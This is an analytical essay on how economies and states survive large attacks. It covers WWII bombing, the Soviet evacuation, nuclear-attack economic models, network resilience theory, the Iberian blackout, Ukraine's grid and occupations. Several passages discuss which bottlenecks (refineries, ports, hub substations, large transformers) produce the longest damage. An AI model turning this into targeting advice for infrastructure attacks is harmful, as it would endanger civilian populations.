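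Attacks on transport did still wider damage. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in a week of August 1944, 550,000 in a week just before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Coal piled up in the Ruhr while factories and locomotives elsewhere ran short of it. Harrison explains that the railways and canals made other substitutions possible. A factory that has lost its usual supplier can turn to another only if something can carry the goods. The American planners of 1943 had ranked transport ninth because they expected a limited attack on such a flexible system to achieve little. By late 1944 the Allies could attack it almost everywhere at once.

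British analysts found that, of 31 railway districts, traffic declined only in the 23 that were bombed, which is good evidence that bombing caused the decline. Their evidence that the decline in rail traffic then reduced arms production is weaker, because it rests on ten months in which everything else was collapsing too. The American investigators also considered the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. But according to Harrison, the Americans thought the Allies should have bombed the oil plants sooner and more often, while the British thought that bombing the railways had done more to end fuel supplies. Harrison and Voth conclude that Germany collapsed only after the Allies had spent far more time and effort than they had expected.

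The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that no single attack permanently stopped an indispensable industry. A single raid could permanently close an individual factory, however, as one did to the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg in August 1944. A nuclear attack could do the same to many plants at once, and it would be more likely to destroy the machine tools, whose survival had allowed quick repairs at Schweinfurt.

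### The Soviet evacuation of 1941

In the second half of 1941 the Soviet Union moved much of its industry out of the path of the German invasion. Workers unbolted machinery in Ukraine, Leningrad and other western regions, loaded it onto trains, and set it up again along the Volga and in the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. The official count for July to November was 1,523 enterprises, most of them large.

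Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet economic planning, later wrote that industrial output fell by more than half between June and November 1941, partly because Germany had captured so much territory. Machines in transit also produced nothing, and some arrived damaged or without their workers. But in 1942 Soviet factories built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, compared with fewer than 7,000 the year before. Civilians bore much of the burden of this recovery. Harrison describes the economy as still shrinking in 1942 while hunger spread.

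The evacuation took five months and depended on working railways and a vast territory beyond the enemy's reach. A missile attack that was over in an hour would leave no time for such a move. A government could disperse its factories beforehand, but it would lose some of the efficiency of large plants every year, whether or not an attack came.

### Bombed cities in Japan

American bombing destroyed large parts of most Japanese cities in 1945. In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2001, final version 2002) used this destruction to test whether a temporary disaster permanently changes where people live. Cities that shrank relative to others during the war tended to grow faster afterwards until they had made up the loss, rather than staying relatively small. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, bombed cities took only about two decades to return to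 their prewar population trends. Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to theirs too.

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal structure recovered even faster, within five years. They attribute this to strong agglomeration forces, meaning that people and businesses gain from being near each other. Families and shopkeepers have reason to return to the center if they expect others to return. The model also allows an outcome in which the center does not recover, so the result depended partly on what people expected.

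These studies measure how people moved within a recovering country. They cannot show that a country would recover if nearly all its cities were destroyed, because Hiroshima could draw migrants, food and building materials from the rest of Japan. Japan also still had a civil service, received American food aid and later traded with a largely undamaged United States. Studies of Germany suggest that such conditions matter. Bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japanese ones had, but the pattern was different in East Germany.

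Outside help reached Hiroshima almost at once, partly because the bomb exploded in the air and left little lingering radiation. In *Nuclear Crash*, Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987) doubt that help would come as quickly in a modern nuclear war. Damage would be widespread, and an attacker could explode weapons on the ground to contaminate an area and keep rescuers out.

### Models of a limited nuclear attack

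The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know how few nuclear weapons could make the American economy collapse. They used a computer model built for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), with hundreds of equations for decisions such as how much a factory orders when its supplies run low. They ran it for several patterns of damage.

| Attack in the model | Manufacturing destroyed | Immediate casualties | Result |
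|---|---|---|---|
| Equal damage to every sector | 40% | 40% of the population killed | Output back to its earlier level in about 25 years |
| Fuel facilities and ports, 239 weapons | 8% | 20 million killed, 5 million injured | Output down by more than half in the first year |
| Fuel, ports and key industries, 331 weapons | 16% | 29 million killed, 7 million injured | Similar long-term damage, with a more unstable start |
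| Large cities and industry | 40% | 60% of the population killed or injured | Collapse within a few years |

The attack on fuel and ports destroys only a fifth as much manufacturing as the evenly spread one but does more lasting harm. It hits over 95 percent of working refineries, every commercial port that can handle imports, the main pipeline junctions and the government's oil reserve. Only about 5 percent of the country's transport can still run. Food from the Midwest doesn't reach the coasts, where people starve, and almost 60 percent of the population dies within two years.

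Sastry and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the national economy breaks up into regional ones, not that all production ends. They think many city dwellers might move to farmland and grow food by hand, which would prevent some starvation but delay industrial recovery. They also think the country could probably rebuild after an attack with two or three dozen weapons.

The result depends heavily on how fast transport recovers, and the researchers had to choose that rate themselves because no comparable disaster had ever happened. In the main version of the fuel attack, transport stops holding back the economy after about a year. Even if transport recovers within months, output is still badly reduced. The main version also leaves out morale. When it is included, a mild loss of confidence keeps output at about a quarter of its old level for 20 years, and a moderate loss brings collapse within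 three years. Other choices, such as leaving out fallout and damage to electronics, favored recovery. The researchers therefore trusted the general trends more than any particular figure.

A 1973 model from the Stanford Research Institute had produced the opposite result. It predicted full recovery within about 15 years, whether the attack used 4 percent or 20 percent of the Soviet arsenal. Sastry and colleagues argue that this result was almost inevitable because the model's equations returned the economy to its historical growth pattern almost immediately after the attack.

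The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, took a middle position in 1979. In OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a ten-missile attack on oil refineries causes immense economic damage and social disruption, but recovery is possible. The missiles would carry at most 100 warheads, less than half as many as in the MIT fuel attack. OTA expected the economy to remain viable after a strike on military forces alone, because the attacker would not be aiming at bottlenecks. It thought an all-out attack might reduce the country to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages.

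OTA assumed that no further nuclear attacks would follow, but called that assumption questionable. It also said that nobody knew how to estimate the chance that industrial civilization would collapse in the areas attacked.

### Adapting before supplies run out

The optimistic and pessimistic studies differ mainly on timing. Substitution takes months. A factory can close for three months while it waits for parts and then reopen, but some shortages, such as a lack of food, become fatal in weeks. Germany could redesign a machine to use fewer bearings because its workers still had food and its trains were still running.

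Shortages can also delay their own repair, since rebuilding a refinery takes trucks and the trucks need fuel. Suppose a country can double its refining capacity every three months. If an attack leaves it with a quarter of its old capacity, it recovers fully in six months, but if the attack leaves only 5 percent, recovery takes about 13 months. Eight months of emergency supplies would last through the first recovery but not the second. Rationing would make supplies last longer, and outside help could speed up the repairs.

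Government decisions can change the outcome too. A 1979 FEMA study, described by The Black Vault, examined whether collapse after a nuclear attack was automatic or good management could prevent it. In the MIT model, output stays near a tenth of its pre-attack level if the government fails to favor investment in transport. Output can also be lower after an attack that injures more people and kills fewer, because the injured need food and care from people who would otherwise be working.

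Wartime experience cannot show how quickly a country would adapt after losing most of its industry at once. The Allies dropped about two megatons of explosives on Germany over several years, while the MIT fuel attack totals about 78 megatons in one blow. German officials could send repair crews from one town to another and adjust their methods between raids. After a much larger attack, there might be few undamaged towns to send help and no officials able to direct it.

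Models based on peacetime data have a related weakness. The FEMA model assumes that an attack leaves the basic structure of the economy unchanged and that scarce resources go where they will help recovery most. After a real attack, people might refuse money, ignore contracts or stay home to protect their families. But they might also invent ways of working together that the model leaves out.

### Food supply after nuclear war or the loss of industry

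Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two thirds of the calories its people ate. By 1942 food was being imported at half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet the calories consumed per person had hardly changed. VoxEU attributes this to the many inessential uses of food in a rich country, along with rationing and increased home production. Bread and potatoes were not rationed at any point in the war. But the adjustment took years, and British ports, farms and railways kept working throughout.

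Modern farms depend on fuel, fertilizer and pesticides from distant factories. In 2024 Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modeled a worldwide loss of industrial infrastructure and estimated that yields of four major crops would be 15 to 37 percent below normal in the first year, while some stocks of these supplies remained, and 35 to 48 percent below normal after they ran out. Those harvests could still feed many people, but not people in cities that trucks and trains couldn't reach.

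Recovery may also depend more on other countries than it did in 1945. The American nonprofit NTI (2025) notes that the world economy, once split into Western and Eastern blocs, is now deeply interconnected. A country that has lost its refineries may need parts that only foreign factories make. Countries that escaped the war could supply them, but might be struggling to feed their own people.

Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the climate, harming countries that no weapon hit. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine and leave more than a billion alive. They assumed that the fires would put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere and that international food trade would stop. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise that high.

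## Network theory and power grids under attack

Undamaged factories and farms are of little use to a country that can no longer move goods, messages or electricity between them. Mathematics can help determine how many connections an attacker must cut before a network stops working. Some of the earliest work on this question began because the US Air Force wanted its stations to be able to communicate after a nuclear attack.

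### Baran's distributed network

Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a communications network to survive an attack in the early 1960s. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) measured survival as the share of stations that remain intact and connected to the largest group of surviving stations. Isolated stations count as lost because they cannot work with the rest. By this measure, a star-shaped network, which sends every message through one center, fails after a single hit to that center. Baran proposed a mesh with no center, in which each station links to several neighbors.

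Baran simulated attacks on meshes of 324 stations. With about three links for every station, a mesh could lose a large share of its stations while nearly all the survivors stayed in contact, and further links added little. But each mesh had a break-point beyond which communication deteriorated rapidly.

An attacker might try to cut the mesh in two instead. Baran calculated that being at least 90 percent confident of cutting all 32 links would take 288 weapons, or nine per link, if each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need so many because, as with missile silos, the attack has to succeed against every target. Even then, the larger piece would contain almost half of the original stations.

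The mesh also needs flexible routing. If an attack destroys a fifth of the stations, a route fixed in advance through ten stations has an 11 percent chance of surviving, and three separate routes of this kind give a 29 percent chance that at least one survives. In Baran's design, each station passes a standard block of data to whichever neighbor currently offers the best path, so a message can take any route that is still open. Engineers now call this packet switching, and the Internet relies on it.

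In an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), Baran explained that adding elements one by one can increase reliability exponentially, but only if the elements fail roughly independently. A common cause of failure, such as a flaw in the routing program, would cancel the gain.

### Networks with hubs

The stations in Baran's mesh all have about the same number of links. Many networks that grow without a plan contain hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared the two types by computer. Each model network had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In the first network, the links joined random pairs of nodes. The second grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This process creates hubs,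 and physicists call the result a scale-free network.

When 5 percent of the nodes in the scale-free network failed at random, the average path between the remaining nodes was as short as before. Most nodes have only a few links, so random failures rarely hit a hub. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled the average path, and removing 18 percent in this order broke the network into small pieces. A sample of about 326,000 web pages broke up after the loss of its most-linked 6.7 percent, and a map of the Internet after the loss of about 3 percent.

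### The percolation threshold

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived a formula for the share of nodes that must fail at random before a large network falls apart. It uses k, the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree. A node reached by following a random link has k links on average, which is more than the mean degree because well-connected nodes are at the end of more links. One of the k links leads back to the starting node, so k − 1 lead onward.

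If a fraction f of the nodes has failed, an average of (k − 1)(1 − f) onward links lead to working nodes. As long as this number is above one, a chain of connections can continue across the network. It reaches one when

share of nodes that must fail = 1 − 1/(k − 1)

In a random network with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so k, the ratio of the two, is 5 and the threshold is 75 percent. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives an equivalent rule for random networks, 1 − 1/(mean degree). Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of only 28 percent for a simulated network of this kind, which conflicts with the formula. The formula is the better guide because anyone can check its derivation.

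Hubs raise k sharply because k depends on squared degrees. Suppose 99 percent of nodes have three links and 1 percent have 103. The mean degree is still 4, but the mean squared degree is 115, which makes k about 29 and the threshold 96 percent. For an Internet-like network of a million nodes, Cohen and colleagues' approximation puts k at about 100 and the threshold at about 99 percent. In networks with such heavy tails, k grows with the size of the network, so the threshold approaches 100 percent.

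Removing the 1 percent of hubs in this example would take away about a quarter of the other nodes' links. The network would still hold together, but its threshold for further random failures would fall from 96 percent to 33 percent. In a second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, Cohen and colleagues note that a targeted attack becomes disruptive well before it reaches the threshold.

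A network can meet the formula's standard for survival even when its largest connected group contains only a tiny share of the original nodes, as may happen close to the threshold. The formula also assumes that a link can join any two nodes, whereas roads, cables and power lines mostly run to nearby places. A large square grid in which every node has four neighbors breaks up after the random loss of about 41 percent of its nodes, compared with 75 percent for the random network.

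### What the hub model leaves out

The physical Internet does not have the structure that the hub model assumes. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, studied routers, the machines that forward data. A router can handle only so much traffic, so one with many links must have slow ones. These routers mostly connect homes and offices at the edges of the network, and losing one cuts off few people besides its own customers. The core consists of fast routers with fewer links each. According to a news summary, *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), the network of routers lacks most of the features that scale-free models predict.

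Albert and colleagues had used a different kind of map, in which each node was a whole network run by one operator. Removing a node means disabling all of that operator's equipment, perhaps in dozens of cities. Their 3 percent threshold is about 190 of these networks, so it does not imply that bombing 190 buildings would break up the Internet.

Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed highly optimized tolerance as another explanation of why systems can be both robust and fragile. Designers have limited resources and use them to protect against the shocks they expect. In a model forest, the best places for firebreaks are where sparks usually fall. The forest then loses few trees in an ordinary year, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a large part of it. The Internet likewise routes data around a dead router very well, but has more trouble with a working router that sends out false routing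 information. A long record of reliability is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand a deliberate attack, because the attacker can look for a shock the designers did not expect.

Networks also depend on each other, as power stations and communications systems do. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), Buldyrev and colleagues modeled two networks in which every node needs a working partner in the other. When a node fails, its partner fails too, which cuts off other nodes and disables their partners in turn.

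If both networks are random with a mean degree of 4, they collapse together in this model after a random loss of 39 percent of the nodes in one of them. A single network would still have 54 percent of its original nodes in one connected group after the same loss. The interdependent pair also collapses with less warning. Just before the threshold, 31 percent of the nodes in each network still work together, and slightly more damage reduces that to almost nothing. An isolated network instead shrinks continuously toward zero, as *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains. Hubs protect a single network against random failures but make an interdependent pair more vulnerable to them.

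In the model, a node stops as soon as its partner does. A real telephone exchange with batteries can run for hours without the grid, and a power station may have staff who can operate it by hand. These backups weaken the dependence between the networks and give engineers time to intervene.

A more basic objection for power grids is that electricity divides among all the available lines according to physical laws, whereas messages can take any open route. Suppose three parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 70. If one fails, the other two have to carry 105 each, so both switch off. A map of the grid would show two good connections remaining after the first failure, when in practice there are none.

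Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated random failures and directed attacks on power networks. They compared two measures based only on a map of the grid's connections with the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure, and concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from the map alone can be misleading.

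### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within half a minute, though nobody had attacked them. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The timeline below combines reports by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, with figures from the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica.

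| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in southern Spain |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses completely |
| 12:44 | Power begins to arrive from France |
| 13:04 | Operators reconnect the line to Morocco |
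| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants restart without outside power |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Two Portuguese plants do the same after failed attempts |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95 percent of demand |

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the demand in both countries. The three disconnections that began the cascade equaled only about 6 percent of that total. Operators had calculated that morning that the grid could lose any single component and keep running.

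The cause was excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says that generators disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Some of them had been holding the voltage down, so losing them raised it further and caused more to disconnect. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before the protective equipment acted. Digital Substation adds that at least ten of the disconnections did not comply with the applicable requirements, meaning that some generators switched off when they should have stayed connected.

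The blackout fits Carlson and Doyle's account of robust yet fragile design. The automatic defenses cut off customers, which helps when there is too little generation. Cutting off customers does not cure high voltage and can make it worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. The blackout also supports Hines and colleagues' warning about maps, since the lines were intact.

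The same protective equipment helped the grid recover. Generators that had switched off in time could start again, and the lines that disconnected at the French border kept the disturbance from spreading through Europe. France and Morocco could then supply power for the restart. Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that the first Spanish substation to regain power got it from France, about ten minutes after the collapse. Portugal took longer to begin restoring power because the two plants meant to restart its grid failed at first. ENTSO-E (2025) notes that reconnection to Spain at 18:36 sped up the rest of Portugal's recovery.

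### Ukraine's grid since 2022

In Ukraine, by contrast, Russia destroys equipment and comes back to destroy the repairs. According to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), Russia has attacked the country's electricity, heating and gas systems every autumn since October 2022 but has never broken Ukraine's will to fight.

The most complete blackout came early, in November 2022, when a handful of missile hits left nearly all of Ukraine dark in satellite images. *EnergyNet Explained* (2025) attributes much of the effect to the grid operator, Ukrenergo, which shut down parts of the system to prevent a cascade. The paper promotes a more decentralized grid, which is a motive to stress the weakness of the existing one, but its account of the shutdowns suggests the damage was less severe than the images implied. Ukraine's nuclear plants had also disconnected, and were supplying power again within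 about two days.

Later campaigns did more lasting harm. In the spring of 2024, Russian strikes disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of Ukraine's peak demand the previous winter. Ukraine had joined the European grid in March 2022, weeks after the invasion, but by the end of 2024 it could import only about 2.1 gigawatts. Other European countries sent used transformers and parts from closed power stations, which helped crews make repairs without waiting for new equipment.

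The attacks in the autumn of 2026 have been among the heaviest. On October 13 they significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Two days later, Ukrenergo's chief executive advised households and businesses to get their own power sources. A November attack cut power to 600,000 people in one region, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*.

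By November 21, the Ukrainian energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, an average of at least 12 a day. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports that the strikes focused on substations that route electricity across several regions. Kostenko (2026) reported in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews that there were over 40 more in the first three days of December, so the pace had not slowed.

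These substations are the closest thing a grid has to hubs, yet most of Ukraine still has electricity for part of each day. One reason is that a missile may damage only some of a substation's equipment, and crews can repair it, whereas network models remove a node permanently. Another is that hourly outage schedules keep demand below what the damaged grid can carry and save power for essential services. This rationing leaves people with far less electricity but avoids an uncontrolled collapse.

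Interdependence between services makes the outages harder to bear. ABC News describes an apartment building in Kyiv that loses heat, gas and water whenever the electricity fails. Helme (2026) reports in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* that in September Ukraine had completed only 47 percent of its plans to protect such services and still faced a 300-megawatt power gap.

Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* that new strikes are damaging equipment before crews can finish fixing it. Oleksandr Danylyuk of the Royal United Services Institute told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage, and described their aim as "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to hide how much capacity remains, so outsiders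 cannot tell how close the grid is to a breaking point.

Russia is making similar preparations, though its government calls the grid stable. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures* that the energy minister has listed mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment among the country's precautions.

### Spares and replacement times

A grid is easy to disrupt because its parts have to stay in balance from second to second. In Iberia, 60 million people lost power without damage to the generators. But such a collapse leaves most of the equipment usable, and engineers can restore the system outward from a few working plants or a neighbor's grid. To cause lasting damage, an attacker has to destroy equipment at many places faster than crews can replace it.

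Large power transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local ones, are the hardest parts of a grid to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, they can weigh hundreds of tons, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. Like the synthetic oil plants in wartime Germany, they have few substitutes.

Suppose a country has 30 spare transformers that crews can install within two months, and factories can deliver five more each month. An attack that destroys 25 takes two months to repair. An attack that destroys 100 uses up the spares and leaves 70 to come from the factories, which takes 14 months, so four times the damage takes seven times as long to repair. Repeated smaller attacks can also use up the spares, but more slowly. If the enemy destroys 15 transformers a month, the country loses ten more than it receives, and the spares run out after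 three months.

The country would still have some power during those 14 months. It could move transformers from less important places, ration electricity as Ukraine does, and run hospitals and water pumps on generators while fuel lasted. How well this worked would depend on whether the crews, roads and factories had survived and whether neighboring countries could help. Spain could restart its grid within hours partly because France still had power.

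## What survived when states were defeated and occupied

Besides supplying electricity, foreign neighbors can shelter a country's government after an enemy has beaten its army and taken its capital. Part of a country's capacity to recover is political capacity, the ability of its people to make decisions together, enforce them and deal with other states. Wars of conquest test this ability severely because the conqueror sets out to replace it. But they usually leave most of the population alive, which a much larger attack might not.

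### The Polish Underground State

Germany invaded Poland on September 1, 1939, and the Soviet Union followed on September 17. By early October they had divided the country between them. The Polish president, interned in Romania, used the constitution's wartime succession rules to name a successor in Paris, and the new government moved to London when France fell. Officers in Warsaw had founded a resistance organization just before the city surrendered. It grew into the Polish Underground State, which had civilian and military branches loyal to the government abroad.

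The government's delegate in Poland, in effect a deputy prime minister living in hiding, ran departments that matched the prewar ministries. Underground courts tried informers and traitors, often in their absence. By common estimates they passed more than 3,000 death sentences, and their agents carried out about 2,500. The Germans had closed the universities and most secondary schools, so teachers held classes in private homes. By 1944 about 100,000 pupils were taking secret secondary classes and perhaps 10,000 students university courses. Secret presses produced well over a thousand newspapers and magazines during the war, and the leading weekly printed more than 40,000 copies an issue at its peak.

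The military branch, the Home Army, had roughly 350,000 members in 1944, though it could arm only a small fraction of them. Its most valuable product was information. Polish networks supplied more than 40 percent of the reports that British intelligence received from occupied Europe. In 1944 Home Army members reached an unexploded V-2 before the Germans did, and an Allied aircraft flew parts of it out. But the Underground State could not protect the population. More than five million Polish citizens died in the war, about three million of them Jews.

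On August 1, 1944, as the Soviet army approached, the Home Army tried to seize Warsaw before the Soviet Union could install its own government there. Cells that the Germans had failed to root out in five years came into the open in one city, giving up concealment and dispersal. The Soviet advance stopped at the Vistula. Perhaps 150,000 civilians died during the 63-day rising, and the Germans then demolished most of what was left of the city.

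The Soviet Union completed the destruction of the Polish underground that Germany had begun. The Home Army's commander dissolved it in January 1945, and in March the Soviet security police arrested 16 underground leaders, including the delegate, after inviting them to talks. A Moscow court convicted most of them. In July the United States and Britain transferred their recognition to a communist-led government in Warsaw. Some armed groups fought on, but an amnesty in 1947 left only a small remnant in the forests. The government in London continued without major allies until December 1990, when its last president handed the insignia of office to Lech Wałęsa, the newly elected president of Poland.

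### What governments in exile lived on

Most of Norway's merchant fleet, the fourth largest in the world, was outside German reach when the invasion began. The government, which fled to London in June 1940, requisitioned about 1,000 of the ships and ran them from London and New York with some 30,000 sailors. The fleet's earnings paid for the government's armed forces and diplomats, so it depended less on British money than most exile governments did. The Germans sank nearly half of the ships, and more than 3,000 sailors died. In May 1945 some 350,000 German troops in Norway surrendered, and about 40,000 resistance members loyal to the government helped to take control of the country.

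In June 1940 France's legal government signed an armistice, kept most of the colonies and the fleet, and settled at Vichy, where the United States sent an ambassador. Charles de Gaulle, a junior minister and newly promoted general, had flown to London with almost no staff. Britain recognized him as the leader of all Free French and funded his movement, but only about 7,000 people had joined by the end of July. In late August, Chad and most of the rest of French Equatorial Africa changed sides, which gave the movement territory, recruits and a capital at Brazzaville. In 1943 de Gaulle's envoy Jean Moulin united the main resistance groups inside France in a single council. The major Allies did not recognize de Gaulle's provisional government until October 1944, two months after the liberation of Paris.

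An exile government needs a host, an income, recognition and links home. Norway's ships made its exile government less dependent on its host, and African territory partly made up for de Gaulle's lack of recognition. Without links home, an exile government is only a group of émigrés. The Polish government kept up its links through couriers, radio and 316 trained soldiers who parachuted into Poland. But it could not keep its recognition once the Soviet army occupied Poland and Poland's allies wanted an agreement with Stalin, and it lost that recognition while it still had about 200,000 troops in the West.

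### How often states have died and returned

Poland's return after a long absence is less unusual than it seems. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) defines state death as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died about every three years, and roughly a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later returned, and nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did.

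According to Fazal's book *State Death*, as cited in Kinstler (2026), *איך מדינות מתות*, 66 of the 207 states in the period had died by 2000, most of them violently. The standard data leave out Indigenous nations, and Fazal notes that including them would add many deaths in North America and Australia. Including them would probably also lower the share of states that returned, because disease, killing and settlement left many of those nations with too few people to reclaim their land.

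The recoveries were not independent of each other, either, because the same Allied victory restored the countries that fell to Germany in the Second World War. According to Kinstler, the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on wars and states, lists these countries twice, once for the period before occupation and once for the period after. If Germany had won, the share of states that returned would be much lower, however bravely their people had resisted.

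Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. It used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's circumstances change its risk of dying in any given year. Location mattered more than power, since buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Lemke's *How States Die* found no relationship between strength and death in a much larger set that includes unrecognized territories. The political scientist Gleditsch calls Lemke's notion of state death unconventional because it includes cases in which a group that holds territory replaces the government.

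These results are a poor guide to the largest powers. The only nuclear-armed state that has disappeared, the Soviet Union, dissolved in 1991 without a foreign attack. Violent state deaths also nearly ceased after 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal thought that norm was crumbling.

### Why most occupations fail

Taking a country is often easier than getting any lasting benefit from it. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examined 24 military occupations since 1815. The study defines occupation as temporary control by a state that claims no permanent right to the territory, so it excludes colonies, annexations and Germany's wartime conquests, which Germany meant to keep. An occupation succeeded if the occupier's interests remained secure well after it ended and the results were worth what the occupier put into it. Seven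 succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed.

Edelstein attributes the failures to a dilemma. An occupier needs years to create a stable and friendly government, but the longer it stays, the more nationalist resistance it provokes and the more impatient its own public becomes. It can gain time if the population wants help with rebuilding, if both sides fear the same outside enemy, or if its promise to leave is believable. His classifications of the 24 cases give the following totals.

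| Condition | Successes | Mixed results | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| External threat to the occupied territory | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No external threat | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Population saw a need for help | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Population's view was mixed | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population saw no need for help | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The pattern for external threats is striking, but all six successes in the top row began around the end of the Second World War. The sample therefore cannot separate the effect of fear of a new enemy from the effects of exhaustion, total defeat or the occupiers' willingness to spend money. Edelstein also judged each outcome himself and considered the groups too small for a standard significance test. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards* summarizes a later version with 26 cases that describes the same dilemma.

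An occupation that counts as a failure can still burden the occupied for decades, as Britain's did in Egypt from 1882 to 1954. A conqueror who does not care about winning consent may also do better than Edelstein's cases suggest, because working factories and railways are useful to an occupier too. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in the 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?* that ruthless conquerors can profit from modern industrial countries.

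### Iraq and Afghanistan after quick defeats

American-led forces invaded Iraq on March 20, 2003, and took Baghdad on April 9. The occupation authority then dissolved the army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public jobs. This left several hundred thousand men with military training and no salary, in a country full of poorly guarded ammunition depots. Insurgents turned shells from the depots into roadside bombs. By the time American troops withdrew in December 2011, about 4,500 of them had died.

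Before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's chief of staff estimated that an occupation would take several hundred thousand troops. About 150,000 foreign troops were there in mid-2004. Byman (2008), in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, reviews competing explanations for the failure, including the shortage of troops, the lack of preparation for an insurgency and the hasty purge of Baathists. In 2004, Edelstein thought Iraq was heading for failure because it met none of his three conditions. The ability to resist outlasted the old state. Hussein's government never returned, and rival armed groups fought each other as well as the Americans.

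In Afghanistan, the defeated rulers returned to power. American aircraft and Afghan ground forces drove the Taliban out of Kabul in November 2001 and out of Kandahar, their last stronghold, in December. Their leaders regrouped in Pakistan, where the United States was unwilling to send an army after them. The foreign force fighting their insurgency peaked at about 140,000 troops. The Taliban retook Kabul on August 15, 2021, as the last American forces were leaving.

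Fazal counts both invasions as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's territory. The Taliban's recovery also shows that an armed movement needs little industry. The Taliban could sustain itself with recruits, small arms, taxes on trade and opium, and a refuge across the border. Similar resources might let a political movement survive the defeat of an industrial country, but they would not restart the country's refineries or feed its cities.

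### Germany, Japan and the Baltic partisans

Germany and Japan had millions of trained soldiers in 1945, yet almost none fought the occupiers. The Nazis had prepared a guerrilla force called Werwolf. In March 1945 its agents murdered the American-appointed mayor of Aachen, but the organization achieved little else and faded after the surrender. In Japan a group of officers tried and failed to stop the broadcast of the emperor's surrender message. Japanese armies across Asia then laid down their weapons, and an initial occupation force of 450,000 met almost no violence.

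Exhaustion is one explanation. Both countries were hungry and in ruins, and the war had discredited the leaders who started it. But Poland was at least as devastated, and thousands of Poles went on fighting in 1945.

The way the wars ended probably mattered too. German commanders signed a surrender, and the Japanese emperor, whom soldiers had sworn to obey, told them to stop fighting. The Americans let him keep his throne. No one with comparable authority surrendered for Poland in 1939 or for Iraq in 2003. France in 1940 partly supports this explanation, because its legal government accepted defeat and armed resistance stayed small for the next two years. Many West Germans and Japanese also feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, which made American troops useful to them.

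In the Baltic states, by contrast, people resisted and lost. The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and when its army returned in 1944, partisans took to the forests. Lithuania alone had about 30,000 at the peak, in a population of under three million. Soviet forces killed roughly 20,000 Lithuanian partisans over the following years. To attack the partisans' food supply, they also deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries within days in March 1949, many from farming families, and pushed most of the remaining farmers into collectives. Britain sent agents by boat, but Soviet counterintelligence had penetrated the operation. Organized resistance was over by about 1953.

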